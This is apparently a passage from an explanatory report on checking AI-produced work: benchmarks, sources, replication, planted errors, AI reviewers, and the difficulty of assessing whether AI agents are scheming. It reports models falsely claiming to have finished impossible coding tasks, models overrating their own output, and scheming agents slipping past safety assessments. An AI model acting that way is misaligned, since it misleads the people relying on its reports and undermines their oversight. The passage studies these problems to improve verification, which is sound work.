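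Hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, though, because each time a developer learns that a model failed and adjusts it, some information about the tests leaks into the next version. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare training a model for a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to coaching a student for one exam. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, also gives models real tasks from its own work and has people grade the results. The two methods can give different results. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra scored 17 percentage points lower on the real tasks (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

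Checking correctness also requires knowing what the right answer is. A machine can recognise a crash without understanding the program's purpose, which is why fuzzing works on almost any program. A logic bug, such as the ignored refund, breaks a rule that the developer may never have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives this as the reason automated tools rarely detect such bugs. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A reviewer who tests each stated requirement is looking for the same kind of bug by hand.

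### Sources, replication and records

For a written report, the nearest thing to a test is a source that the reader can open. A reader who tries to open an invented reference will discover the problem at once. A real reference that doesn't support the claim takes longer to catch, because the reader has to find the relevant passage. The producer can shorten that search by quoting the exact words or giving the page. The check is quick enough to do on a sample. If a tenth of a report's references were faulty, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

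Cited sources reveal little about what the producer left out. An AI model could support every sentence of a market report with a genuine article and still omit the three articles that support the opposite conclusion. The reader would have to search independently to notice, so the model would save them less work.

Independent replication means somebody else does the work again, or enough of it to see whether the result holds. Rubinstein repeated the Lean checks of the Riemann proof on his own university's computers and got the same result. Repeating a calculation rules out a slip in running it, but not a mistake in its design. If a study compares the wrong two groups, its code will give the same misleading answer on every computer. A scientist who gathers new data with a different method can catch more, but may take as long as the original study did.

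There are often too few people to do even the shorter kind of checking. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects, and by late May 2026 outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that 1,726 of those reviewed, or 91%, were real. That rate may not hold for the other 21,119 if the firms didn't review a random sample.

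Records of the work make replication easier. Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks, which anyone can run, and a dated log that includes the problems he met. A second checker can use such a log to decide where to look, but it is much weaker as evidence by itself, particularly if the producer wrote it. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures in which 29% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained a false claim to have finished an impossible coding task. A log that the testing software writes automatically is harder to fake, provided the AI agent cannot edit it.

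### Planting errors to test the checkers

A manager can plant mistakes to find out whether reviewers catch them. Airports have long tested X-ray screeners this way. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It then displays a message showing that the picture was a test and whether the screener caught it, and it records any miss.

This measures each screener's hit rate, which can't be measured from real threats alone because they are too rare. It also keeps screeners from seeing threats so rarely that they stop expecting them.

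Some evidence supports the second benefit. In 2013 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported on 125 newly trained US airport screeners who searched simulated bags. In the first three rounds, at most 5% of bags contained a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the next round, half the bags contained a threat and the screeners learned the result each time. When threats became rare again in a final round, the screeners found more of them than in the first three rounds. They had also become readier to call a bag dangerous, so some of the gain probably came with more false alarms. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, so practice may also explain part of the gain. The experiment used a burst of extra threats rather than the occasional ones screeners see at work, and it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

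Planted errors could be used on AI work in the same way, and they would also let a company estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed without anybody having to find them. Suppose the company plants 50 errors in a large batch of AI-written reports and its reviewers catch 20, or 40%. If they also catch 12 real errors, there were probably about 30 real ones, so about 18 got through.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If real errors were twice as hard to catch, there would have been 60 of them, and 48 would have got through. Programmers in the coding experiment fixed some planted defects far more often than others, so the estimate depends heavily on which errors are planted. Planted errors may also have surface flaws. In 2022, Swiss researchers asked airport screeners to rate a sample of the projected threat images, and the screeners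 found about a third unrealistic. A screener who learned to recognise bad image editing would score well but might still miss a real bomb. A company would also have to keep a list of its planted errors and remove every one before anyone used the reports.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers do not get bored and can read everything, which would relieve the shortage of human reviewers. They already find real mistakes. On the weekend after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

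A report of a specific error is useful because a person can check it. If an AI reviewer reports that line 40 fails when a member gets a refund, anyone can run that case. But if the reviewer reports no errors, the person has nothing specific to check and must decide how far to trust the reviewer.

That trust is risky if the reviewer has the same weaknesses as the producer. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The finding covers only six models and one organisation's tasks, and Epoch's staff judged which work was better. But a model that overrates its own reports is poorly suited to finding their faults, so when a company uses the same model to write and review, the review is less independent than it seems.

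How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. If each misses 20 errors in 100 and their misses are unrelated, about four get past both, compared with 20 if they miss the same ones. Choosing a reviewer model from another company should help, though models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. A company can test this by planting errors, counting how many get past both reviewers, and comparing that count with the number it would expect if the misses were unrelated.

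### Tasks without clear criteria

Every method so far needs somebody who can recognise a right answer, or at least a wrong one. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that for some of the most important AI work, nobody can do this. They examine a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help to show that the next is safe. The final product would be a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the new agent is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

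Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, differ from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria and on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though nobody can define exactly what makes it one. But people's approval is poor evidence of correctness on fuzzy tasks where their judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, though they had no good evidence for it. An AI model trained on their approval would have learned to write convincing papers about the aether.

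Safety assessments contain at least two such tasks. One is judging how much researchers can infer about real behaviour from substitutes, such as tests of honesty, since they can't put an advanced agent in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Another is combining many results whose uncertainties are connected.

The second task can go wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose ten studies all suggest that an agent is safe, but a scheming agent would pass each one 20% of the time. If the studies' errors are unrelated, a scheming agent would pass all ten about once in ten million times. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would miss any scheming agent, it would pass all ten about once in 20 times. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that the agent is scheming at nearly 5%, instead of practically zero.

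People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why they would be harder to catch when AI does the research. Training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people tend to overlook. Agents may also make errors that no person would, so reviewers will not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that this is a test. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and reviewers hurry when there is a lot of research to check. Eventually the arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

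Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it, as they did with the aether. A company that relies on a faulty sales forecast will find out when the sales figures arrive. The first clear sign of an error in a safety assessment could be a dangerous system already in use. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents would have to do these tasks well the first time, and that training them on human approval cannot achieve this.

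They see two possible routes. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design good new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. Checking that the skill has carried over also requires judging the harder task, which was the original problem. Researchers would need either a theory that reliably predicts what carries over or a better way to judge the hard task.

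The other route, scalable oversight, is meant to supply that better way by breaking a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer. In debate, for instance, two AI agents argue opposite sides until the dispute comes down to a single point, which a person decides. Bowkis and colleagues identify two unsolved problems. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and connected, as in the example of the ten studies.

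This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement, and its authors acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. It applies most strongly where a mistake would be disastrous and slow to appear, which is not true of most office work or programming. Within those limits, it is hard to answer with the methods described here. A machine-checked proof needs a precise statement, and nobody has one for "this agent is not scheming". Planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch mistakes that people already know how to make.

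Experiments can address parts of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, and testing whether an oversight method brings the non-experts closer to the experts' answers. They also suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the right answer exists but the agents have not seen it. In another proposed exercise, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error escape which kinds of review, at least for errors that the first team's agent can produce.
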